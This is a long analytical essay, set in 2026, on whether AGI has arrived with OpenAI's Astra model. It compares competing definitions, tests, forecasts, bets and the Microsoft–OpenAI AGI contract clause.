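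The next version of the test may demand more than ARC Prize's own definition of AGI does. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the members of the public who tried its games could solve them without training. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve itself again. Few people are great innovators, and nobody has redesigned their own brain. It would be hard to say that a machine fell short of human intelligence if it failed such a test but matched ordinary people at everything else.

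## By which definitions has AGI arrived?

A machine can be AGI by one definition and fall well short of another. Several people announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived, but some gave no definition and the rest gave different ones.

### What people claimed in 2026

The most carefully argued claim that AGI has arrived came in February, seven months before GPT-6 Astra. In a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered that it does. They concluded that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They meant the leading language models as a group, so their claim doesn't depend on any one product.

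Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more tentative when the company launched Astra on 3 September. He told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might decide in a couple of years that AGI had arrived around this time, perhaps with this model. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes a firmer remark: "For me personally, I do think we're there." In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI a "blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but it hadn't happened that way.

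Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without hedging on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", crediting Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". In his post, Huang gave the number of Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train the model but did not say what he meant by AGI.

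In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang when an AI would be able to start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang accepted this definition and answered, "I think we've achieved AGI," adding that Fridman hadn't said the company had to stay that valuable (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). Later in the same conversation, he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. TechSpot reports that on a later earnings call he called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. The second claim is close to a contradiction, since researchers adopted the term for machines that are not limited to certain tasks.

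Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly did, since Nvidia sells AI chips and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. This doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence beyond his word.

The critics mostly accept that Astra is a strong model, but they dispute what to call it. In the online forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Marcus's first reaction, that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance". Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Finding one would refute the claim that Astra matches every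 human cognitive ability, but Astra could still count as AGI under a definition that allows gaps.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, did not believe Astra was AGI, because no definition or measure was stable enough to judge it by. Her argument is a good reason to withhold judgement, but it isn't evidence that Astra falls short, because showing that would also require a stable standard.

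### Can a machine be generally intelligent with gaps?

Chen and colleagues think a machine with gaps in its abilities can still count as AGI, because people have gaps too. Erika Johnson, who reported on their comment for the University of California, writes that they look for breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They don't require perfection or mastery of every task, since no person has either. They also don't require a machine to work like a brain or surpass people.

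They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest covers literacy and ordinary conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argue that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third can't be necessary for AGI because hardly any human reaches it.

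This may be too generous a way to judge machines, though it is sensible for people. An olympiad medallist could almost certainly learn her way around a new office, but a machine can have one ability and lack others that accompany it in people, as in Nguyen's example of 9.11 and 9.9. Each of a machine's abilities therefore needs its own test.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of AGI. They say it originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which success on benchmarks is not enough to show. They are partly right about the term's history. Goertzel and Pennachin, whose book popularized the term, required a "reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", as quoted by Kahn, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when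 the system was built. But Gubrud had already used the phrase for machines that could replace people in factories and armies, so there was no single original standard for Chen and colleagues to abandon.

They also object to judging by behaviour, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them and could then do so with photographs they had never seen. Few would credit the pigeons with general, flexible reasoning. Likewise, language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings but used different criteria. When evidence was thin or conflicting, people became less confident or declined to judge, while the models still tended to answer confidently.

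Chen and colleagues can accept that machines think differently, since they never required machines to think like humans. But the finding of overconfidence counts as a gap in ability, because someone who is equally sure whatever the evidence is a worse judge. A test could show this by asking how confident she is as well as what she concludes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also rely on behaviour more than they admit. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as part of the older tradition, but its formula counts only the rewards an agent earns. Some of their evidence about AI at work dates from 2023, so it is of little use for judging the systems now in dispute.

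Chen and colleagues argue that gaps in ability don't rule out intelligence, since people have false memories and biases and still count as intelligent. They also point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with others almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, to show that intelligence doesn't require movement. That seems right, but it is less obvious that the same holds for memory or judgement, because losing those can leave a person unable to do much of what we mean by thinking.

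*Turing cycles* (2026) makes a different objection, that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Many people use the second phrase for a particular standard, such as matching a well-educated adult, so one can agree that a language model has some general intelligence without agreeing that it has met that standard.

### Generality and skill as separate scales

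The scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 is compatible with both opinions because it rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can handle.

| Level | Performance compared with people |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults |
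| Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level can apply to a narrow system or a general one. Deep Blue was a Virtuoso at chess and could do nothing else. The researchers rated the first ChatGPT as Emerging AGI because it could attempt almost any task that involves text but did many of them badly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the Competent level fits most earlier ideas of AGI, and that no public system had reached that level on the evidence it considered. A Competent AGI has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, but the scale doesn't list those tasks.

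Someone who says AGI arrived years ago and someone who says it still hasn't may therefore both be right, if one means Emerging and the other means Competent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds the first view. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He argues that a program has to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word of a text, so one that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He thinks language and reasoning are harder to separate in language models than in people, who can lose their language to brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess.

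Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, sets a higher standard for intelligence. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than we do from far less reading, instead of needing the whole internet. This is close to Chollet's idea of efficient learning. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, complains that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His first complaint is odd if the standard is human intelligence, since most people can also do only intellectual work that Goertzel could do.

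Like DeepMind's researchers, the consultancy Forrester divides AGI into stages. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* places Astra in the lowest of its four stages of AGI, using a definition Forrester published in August 2025. That definition describes AGI as software that pursues goals on its own across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Astra wrote its own software tools while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games and learned as it went, although it lost what it had learned when the run ended. Forrester considers Astra's collaboration weak.

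Forrester wrote its criteria a year before Astra, so it can't have fitted them to the model. But its lowest stage only requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system could meet that without being able to work across domains or on its own, the two abilities that made the definition one of AGI.

### Ten domains and one zero

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote with 32 co-authors, including Marcus, requires much more than this. They wanted to know whether a machine has the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, so they adapted the tests that psychologists give to people. The tests cover ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by looking for groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. Each domain is worth 10%, and a machine must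 score 100% to meet the definition.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
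| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total score more than doubled between the two models, but both scored zero for storing memories. Tests of that ability include recalling a story, repeating a short text exactly after a delay, and following a user's preferences over time without a reminder. The paper scores only these two models, and GPT-5 came out more than a year before Astra, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't show how Astra would score.

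Suppose a later machine gets full marks in nine domains and still can't store memories. Its score is

9 × 10% + 1 × 0% = 90%

This machine is probably further from AGI than it sounds. An employee like it would arrive every morning with no memory of the day before. She might be brilliant at any problem she could finish by evening, but she couldn't get to know a client or learn from last month's mistakes. Hardly anyone would say that she had nine-tenths of an ordinary adult's versatility.

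Under the paper's own rule, this machine is not AGI, because it scores 90% and the rule requires 100%. Adding up the scores becomes a problem only if the pass mark is lowered, since a total of 100% already requires full marks in every domain. But there is a good reason to lower it. The sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Plenty of well-educated adults would miss one or the other, so a pass mark of 100% could exclude many of the people on whom the definition is based.

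If the pass mark is lower, changing how the scores are combined can reverse the verdict. Machine A below is the one with no memory storage, and Machine B is fairly good at everything.

| Machine | Score in each domain | Total | Rule 1: total of at least 85% | Rule 2: at least 7% in every domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% in nine, 0% in one | 90% | AGI | Not AGI |
| B | 8% in all ten | 80% | Not AGI | AGI |

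Both rules use the same ten scores, but only a total lets strength in mathematics make up for having no memory. The framework Google DeepMind researchers published in March 2026 uses a minimum. As Kahn describes it, a system would have to match the median adult in all ten of the framework's "faculties", which include attention and social cognition. Google DeepMind had earlier proposed a scale that requires a given level of performance on most tasks, and Machine A might do well on that scale.

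A minimum fits the word "versatility" better, but it can be too strict a test of intelligence. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. He still scored above average on an intelligence test two years later. It would be strange to say he had no general intelligence, though he had lost much of a normal adult's versatility. So a person may reasonably accept Machine A if they think of AGI as intelligence, or reject it if they think of AGI as versatility.

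The total also depends on how one divides the mind into domains. If the paper had counted storing and retrieving memories as one domain, Machine A would have full marks in eight of nine equally weighted domains and half marks in the ninth. Its score would be 8.5/9, or about 94%, which is four points higher, although it would still forget everything overnight.

It isn't clear what should count as memory. The Stratechery interviewer suggested that an AI which learns continuously might be AGI, and that the ability to write things down had already made today's systems much more useful. Brockman replied that whether a system keeps its memories in its network or in written notes is a detail, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. *A Definition of AGI*, by contrast, aims to test underlying abilities directly, because a system might pass more general tasks through "compensatory strategies".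 If notes count as memory, a model that scores zero on memory could score quite well without being changed. The disagreement resembles the one over how much of its own reasoning Astra should keep during the ARC games.

### What would most valuable work mean?

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether a machine outperforms people at most economically valuable work, regardless of how it thinks. Rebecca Johnson objected in Information Age that this definition contains a value judgement, because what counts as valuable work depends on wages, laws and what societies choose to reward. She also thought it favours productivity over things like care and ethical judgement.

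Whether a machine can do "most" work also depends on how work is measured. A town might have 70 clerks who earn $40,000 a year each and 30 engineers who earn $120,000 each. A machine that outperforms every clerk but no engineer can do the work of 70% of the town's workers. But the clerks earn only $2.8 million of the town's $6.4 million in wages, so the machine can do only 44% of the work by value. If employers then replace the clerks, pay for clerical work will probably fall, which would reduce the machine's share by value and could leave it further from AGI by that measure.

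The charter also requires "highly autonomous" systems, so completing a task is not enough to meet it. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, he told Roytburg, but he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". A machine that needs supervision throughout may help a person with the work without being able to replace them. Halperin's example is only one task, done by an earlier model than Astra.

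Fridman's test of a $1 billion company seems more exact, but it measures business success, which doesn't require most human abilities. A machine might pass because investors excited about AI pushed the company's value past $1 billion, or fail because a competitor had better luck. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that until someone built such a business with AI alone, or nearly alone, "it's a hypothetical". So even by the standard Huang accepted in March, his claim was a prediction about what AI could do.

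Another OpenAI phrase, "generally smarter than humans", is no easier to apply. As Rebecca Johnson asked, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" The Next Web reports that Brockman used this definition for Astra, while the AGI Society says that neither he nor Huang specified a definition. Without answers to Johnson's questions, it makes little difference which account is correct.

### Astra against the tests researchers had proposed

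The people announcing AGI had offered no test for it, so on 10 September the AGI Society, which has a conference and journal on the subject, compared Astra's published results with tests and frameworks from the past 75 years. It stated that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. ARC Prize independently tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3. These scores are impressive, but they measure different abilities on different scales, and the AutomationBench score is not the percentage of people's work that Astra can do.

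Many of the older tests had no direct counterpart. The comparison lists only "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier models, for both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by originating something that its designers cannot explain by how they designed it. Astra would probably do well at the imitation game if GPT-4.5 did, but that is an inference. Results on the Lovelace Test are harder to extrapolate, because Astra's designers would have to try to explain what it produced.

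Other proposals require abilities that no language model has by itself. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, a machine has to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, so it needs a robot body. Those who think, as Chen and colleagues do, that intelligence doesn't require movement will see this as a fault in the test. To pass Nils Nilsson's employment test, machines must be able to do the jobs that people are paid to do. This test raises the same difficulties as OpenAI's charter.

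The comparison also includes ten tasks that Marcus proposed with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of the well-educated adult standard, but very few well-educated adults could write that screenplay. Forrester complains that several tasks sound more like superintelligence. That is fair for the harder tasks, though someone who could do all ten would certainly be versatile.

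Marcus therefore has two standards, and a machine could meet only one of them. It might match a well-educated adult in all ten domains of the definition he signed and still fail to write a prize-winning film. He can consistently say that Astra has not been shown to meet either standard. His position would be more awkward if a machine met one and he then appealed to the other.

The AGI Society also points out that if one model is good at mathematics, a second at operating computers and a third at driving, it doesn't follow that any of them is general. People who claim that AGI has arrived have to say which system they mean and count only what that system can do. For example, within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A different, more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had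 only helped to check it.

### One claim under several definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June 2026, made this kind of comparison more systematically. J. E. Aguilera Briones, a business innovation researcher in Mexico, sorted definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement. He then asked whether each kind of definition would confirm a simplified claim that present systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

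| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Certified |
| Position on a scale of capabilities | Not certified |
| Scores on psychological tests | Not certified |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not certified |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence of replacement |
| Nothing, because AGI is not fit for yes-or-no verdicts | No verdict |

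The claim passes in only one row, and almost automatically, because it says that machines perform well on many tasks and that row's definition counts performance on tasks. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, much of the claim's persuasive force comes from mixing two standards without saying so. It takes the "well-educated adult" from the psychological definition, which makes it sound demanding, but replaces that definition's tests with the much easier requirement of doing well on many tasks.

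This diagnosis is useful, but the table is only a demonstration. Aguilera Briones chose, scored and applied the definitions by himself, and he says others need to repeat the exercise before the method can be treated as validated. His evidence comes from sources from 2024 and 2025. The row on learning new skills is the most out of date, because it relied on ARC scores from before Astra. Anyone repeating the exercise today might find that row much harder to decide.

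The simplified claim is also weaker than the one in Nature, so refuting it does not refute the original. Chen and colleagues ask for strong performance across several domains and give reasons for allowing gaps, whereas "many cognitive tasks" could all come from one domain.

Besides scoring definitions, the paper proposes asking who wrote a definition, who gains from its result, who checks that result and who may revise the definition. The answers help show whether outsiders have reason to trust the definition as a public standard. They don't show whether it is correct, because an interested party can write a good definition.

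### Could more evidence end the disagreement?

Aguilera Briones doubts it. He draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argued in 1956 that some concepts are essentially contested, meaning that people will always disagree about how to apply them, for reasons other than confusion. Democracy was one of Gallie's examples. Two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections and courts and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one cares most about majority rule and the other about individual rights. Calling a country democratic is partly praise, so neither will give up the word.

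"Intelligence" has several of the features Gallie described. It is a term of approval, it has many parts, and people on each side know that others use it differently. A related argument is that every test of intelligence contains a judgement about which abilities matter. Someone chose to make memory storage and speed each count for 10% of the AGI score. Another person might give speed nothing and kindness 20%, and they can't find out which weighting is right by measuring the machine more carefully.

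This argument is a strong reason to doubt that the next benchmark will settle the matter, but it doesn't show that people will disagree forever. Aguilera Briones writes that a definition is contested and "not merely immature" if it can give both yes and no for the same system, depending on how it is applied. But immature concepts can also give conflicting results. Early thermometers gave different readings for the same water, and physicists eventually resolved the differences. One of Gallie's conditions was that the rivals share an original example from which their uses of the concept derive. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets that condition, though human beings seem an obvious candidate for the example. If they are, researchers can study them for some help in deciding what a test should cover.

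Definitions also show signs of converging. Legg and Hutter found overlap among older definitions of intelligence. Hendrycks's team and the Google DeepMind researchers each drew on psychology, arrived at ten broad abilities, and compared machines with adults who have had some education. They still disagree about which abilities to list and whether to add up the scores or set a minimum for each. But they measure largely the same things, so their disagreement is much narrower than one between a cognitive scientist and a chip manufacturer.

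The rest of the disagreement matters more when machines are uneven. At present, they tend to be far better at some things than others, so almost every choice of weights or pass mark can change the verdict. If later machines fill in the gaps, those choices will matter less. A machine that scored the full 10% in each of the ten domains would pass with any weights, whether one added up the scores or set a minimum for each.

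More evidence could therefore end the practical disagreement without settling how to define AGI, just as historians still dispute who flew first but agree that airliners fly. Evidence could also settle some narrower questions now, such as what Astra would score for storing memories with and without its notes. But it couldn't settle whether to think of AGI as versatility or as intelligence, and while machines remain uneven, that choice can determine whether someone says AGI has arrived.

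## What happens when money or a forecast depends on the verdict?

Researchers who disagree about whether AGI means versatility or intelligence can keep working and change their minds later, but people who have tied a payment to AGI have to settle whether it has arrived. Suppose one company has agreed to pay another $4 billion a year until AGI arrives. If one honest expert says it arrived in 2027 and another says 2030, $12 billion depends on which date the companies accept. The company that pays has a reason to prefer the earlier date, and the company that receives the money has a reason to prefer the later one.

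Forecasters face a milder version of the problem. People can check a forecast of a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 only if they can tell in 2030 whether AGI has arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the experts' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and the researchers directed and checked them.) The experts' median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116, 69 years later. A newspaper could call either date a forecast of AGI, and its readers would not know which was meant. Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement, because people with the same definition and the same data still often reach very different conclusions.

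### A contract that ended at AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract of roughly this kind for years. The programmer Simon Willison traced it through the companies' announcements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). In July 2019, when Microsoft first invested, OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, explains that OpenAI's board would declare when AGI had been achieved, and that the clause was meant to stop AGI from becoming one company's private property.

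The only public definition was the phrase about economically valuable work in OpenAI's charter. It was enough to describe a mission but a poor basis for taking away Microsoft's rights. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, and neither had a test that the other was bound to accept.

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Neither company had disclosed the agreement, so the figure depends on that report.

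This is a very odd definition of AGI, because a company could make $100 billion from a program that only designed drugs, or make nothing from an AGI that it gave away. But it was a reasonable term for a contract, because it let the investors get their promised returns before Microsoft lost its rights. It was also less exact than it looks, because the systems only had to be *able* to generate the profits. The companies could have argued about a sales forecast long before anyone had the money.

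In October, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI could therefore no longer decide the question alone, though the announcement did not specify the panel's members or the test they would apply. OpenAI and Microsoft also made less depend on the verdict, since Microsoft would now keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if AGI came first. In February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved had not changed.

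Two months later OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on new terms. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032 |
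| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | None, as the licence is no longer exclusive |

The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from its phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that the clause was gone. Brockman seems to have confirmed this in September. According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether his talk of an AGI era was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had any connection with the Microsoft agreement.

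A date is easier to apply than a definition because companies with opposing interests can agree on whether it has passed. But a fixed date doesn't tie the licence to the arrival of AGI, which was the purpose of the original clause. If AGI arrives in 2028, Microsoft will keep its licence for about four more years, and if it arrives in 2040, the licence will have expired long before. The change suggests that the companies would rather not base payments on the concept of AGI. It doesn't prove that they thought AGI impossible to define, since they had ordinary commercial reasons to want certainty.

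### Conditions written years ahead

Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts, can't replace AGI with a date, because the date is what it wants to know. It wrote down conditions instead. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* required a single system to do four things:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots.
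- Score at least 90% on a good set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences in which it takes common sense to see what a pronoun refers to, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big."
- Do as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
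- Learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

The system also had to be integrated enough to, for example, explain its exam answers, so that nobody could pass by combining four specialised programs. Metaculus later renamed the target "weakly general AI". The new name is more accurate, since a machine could do all four tasks and still be unable to do most office jobs.

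The Loebner condition is out of date. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the 2018 finals, in which four judges each questioned a chatbot and a person in four 25-minute rounds. A chatbot had to fool half the judges to win the silver medal, and none ever did. The organisers dropped this format in 2019 and then ended the contest.

Metaculus had asked for a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so the condition can still be met without the contest, but someone now has to decide which tests are of that type. Its administrators have said they take it to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. On that reading, the experiment that GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 would probably not count, because the judges were students and paid volunteers who had five minutes each. Another Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), depended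 on the medal itself, and Metaculus judged it "Ambiguous" about a month after opening it.

The limit on SAT exams may also cause trouble. It was a sensible way to stop a machine from training heavily on past tests, but developers now train leading models on so much of the internet that most have probably seen more than ten. A model could be excellent at mathematics and fail for this reason alone. Writers of exact conditions have to refer to particular contests, exams and games, and over several years those can end or leak into training data. Metaculus still had to provide for disputes, which the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing would settle by majority vote.

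Marcus and Brundage relied less on named contests in the ten tasks they published in December 2024 as the terms of a bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sorts the tasks by the kind of person who could do them.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the plot; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
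| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. As an ordinary bet, this would suit Brundage only if he thought the chance of AI doing eight was above 10/11, or about 91%. They have since pledged to give the money regardless of who wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities.

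The pass mark of eight gives odd results. A machine that did everything in the first two rows would fail with a score of six, while another could score eight without being able to follow a film or learn a new game, which most teenagers can do. That is acceptable in a bet, but it makes the result hard to read as a verdict on human-level intelligence.

The outcome also depends on who decides what is "Pulitzer-caliber". Marcus and Brundage give that job to a panel that they choose together, with broad discretion and months to deliberate if necessary. The panel should count a task as done if a system could do it at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. This is fair to Brundage, because few companies would spend $1 million to have a system write obituaries. But the panel may then have to rule on tasks that no machine has done.

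The two men have already had to clarify their terms. They specified that the obituaries should match those in the New York Times, and they made the mathematical task easier after Daniel Litt, a mathematician, raised concerns about it. A system now has to convert all 20 proofs it is given, and these rely on results that are already in libraries of computer-checkable mathematics or within a few pages of what those libraries contain. These changes seem fine, since both men agreed to them publicly and well before the deadline.

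### Leaving the verdict to a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute relies on judges much more heavily. It regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their forecasts of when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it does happen by then, the median expert expects it in 2050. The institute gave a demanding description of AGI, as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, but left the panellists to decide whether a machine fits it.

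The panel gives the forecast a good chance of remaining usable until 2050. Panellists can apply tests that nobody has thought of yet, and they can ignore a machine's failure if the reason is trivial, such as the number of SAT exams it has seen. Metaculus could not have written conditions in advance for every such case.

The drawback is that nobody can check the forecast by examining a machine. Suppose the panel has 100 members in 2040 and 48 of them think AGI exists. If three enthusiasts replace three sceptics who retire, a majority of 51 will say AGI has arrived, even though no machine has changed. The forecasters also have to predict other people's opinions. Someone might be nearly certain that machines will meet the description by 2045 but give a later date because she expects most experts to go on denying it. Her date would then mostly reflect her view of experts rather than of machines.

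This kind of forecast is easy to misread. The institute had earlier asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of several scenarios as the best match for the world in 2030, then reported the answers as if they were probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the two are different, which seems right. If I think there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, my best guess is that nearly everyone will agree tomorrow night that it rained, but I don't think rain is nearly certain. The institute reworded both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

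A panel would be easier to trust if it had to explain its verdict. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* summarises some of the principles that the computer scientist Stuart Shieber has proposed for technology prizes. He wants judges to apply the spirit of the rules over the letter, the public to be able to inspect the result, and the standard to be absolute, so that being the best entrant in a weak year is not enough. Experts voting on AGI could make their verdict open to inspection by publishing the evidence and their reasons along with the votes. They would still have disputes like the one over the longitude prize, but outsiders could see what each dispute was about.

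I expect written tasks and named judges to work better than an open vote for a bet that ends in three years, because most of the tasks will still make sense then. An open vote seems safer for a forecast about 2050. I would not be comfortable using either method to decide who gets $12 billion.

### Grading the evidence for life

Astrobiologists have to report possible signs of life without an agreed definition of it. In 2021 James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and his co-authors proposed in Nature a seven-level scale for grading such reports. Each level reflects how much work scientists have done to rule out other explanations. The right-hand column below adapts the scale to reports that a machine has some ability.

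| Level | Report of life | Report of a machine's ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists detect a possible sign of life | The machine gets a high score |
| 2 | They rule out contamination | Testers rule out that it had seen the answers |
| 3 | They show that life could produce the sign in that place | They show that the ability would produce such a score |
| 4 | They rule out all known non-living causes | They rule out known shortcuts |
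| 5 | They find a second, independent sign | The machine succeeds on a different kind of test |
| 6 | They rule out explanations that others suggest after the announcement | They do the same |
| 7 | Independent observers confirm something else that life there should do | Independent testers confirm something else that the ability should make possible |

If a rover detects methane on Mars, for example, that is level 1. If the gas turns out to have leaked from the rover, the claim fails at level 2. Microbes could make methane there, but so can reactions between water and rock, so the scientists can't claim level 4 until they rule those out. In the meantime, they can publish the finding without calling it life.

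Some of the results in the dispute over AGI look less impressive on this scale. As evidence of intelligence, GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test reaches only level 3, because its instructions about style are a known shortcut. Astra's score on the ARC games is stronger evidence, since Astra had not seen those games, but it also falls short of level 4 until someone finds out how much practice on similar games contributed.

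The comparison fails at the top of the scale. A rock on Mars either has microbes in it or doesn't, and evidence at level 7 would convince nearly everyone. Equally strong evidence about a machine would show that it can, for example, learn unfamiliar games or write good legal briefs, but someone would still have to decide which abilities are enough for AGI.

### What an arrival claim should state

A claim that some existing system is AGI therefore needs to begin with a definition and its purpose. The $100 billion threshold might work for dividing profits between investors, but it would be absurd in a psychology journal. Readers who know the purpose can judge whether the definition suits it, even if they would define AGI differently for another purpose.

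The claim should also identify the exact system, including the version, the harness, the tools and any human help. Astra's two very different scores on the same games are enough to justify this requirement.

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that people can argue about which humans set the standard, so the claim should also say who was in the human comparison group, how much practice they had, and whether they had the same time and tools as the machine.

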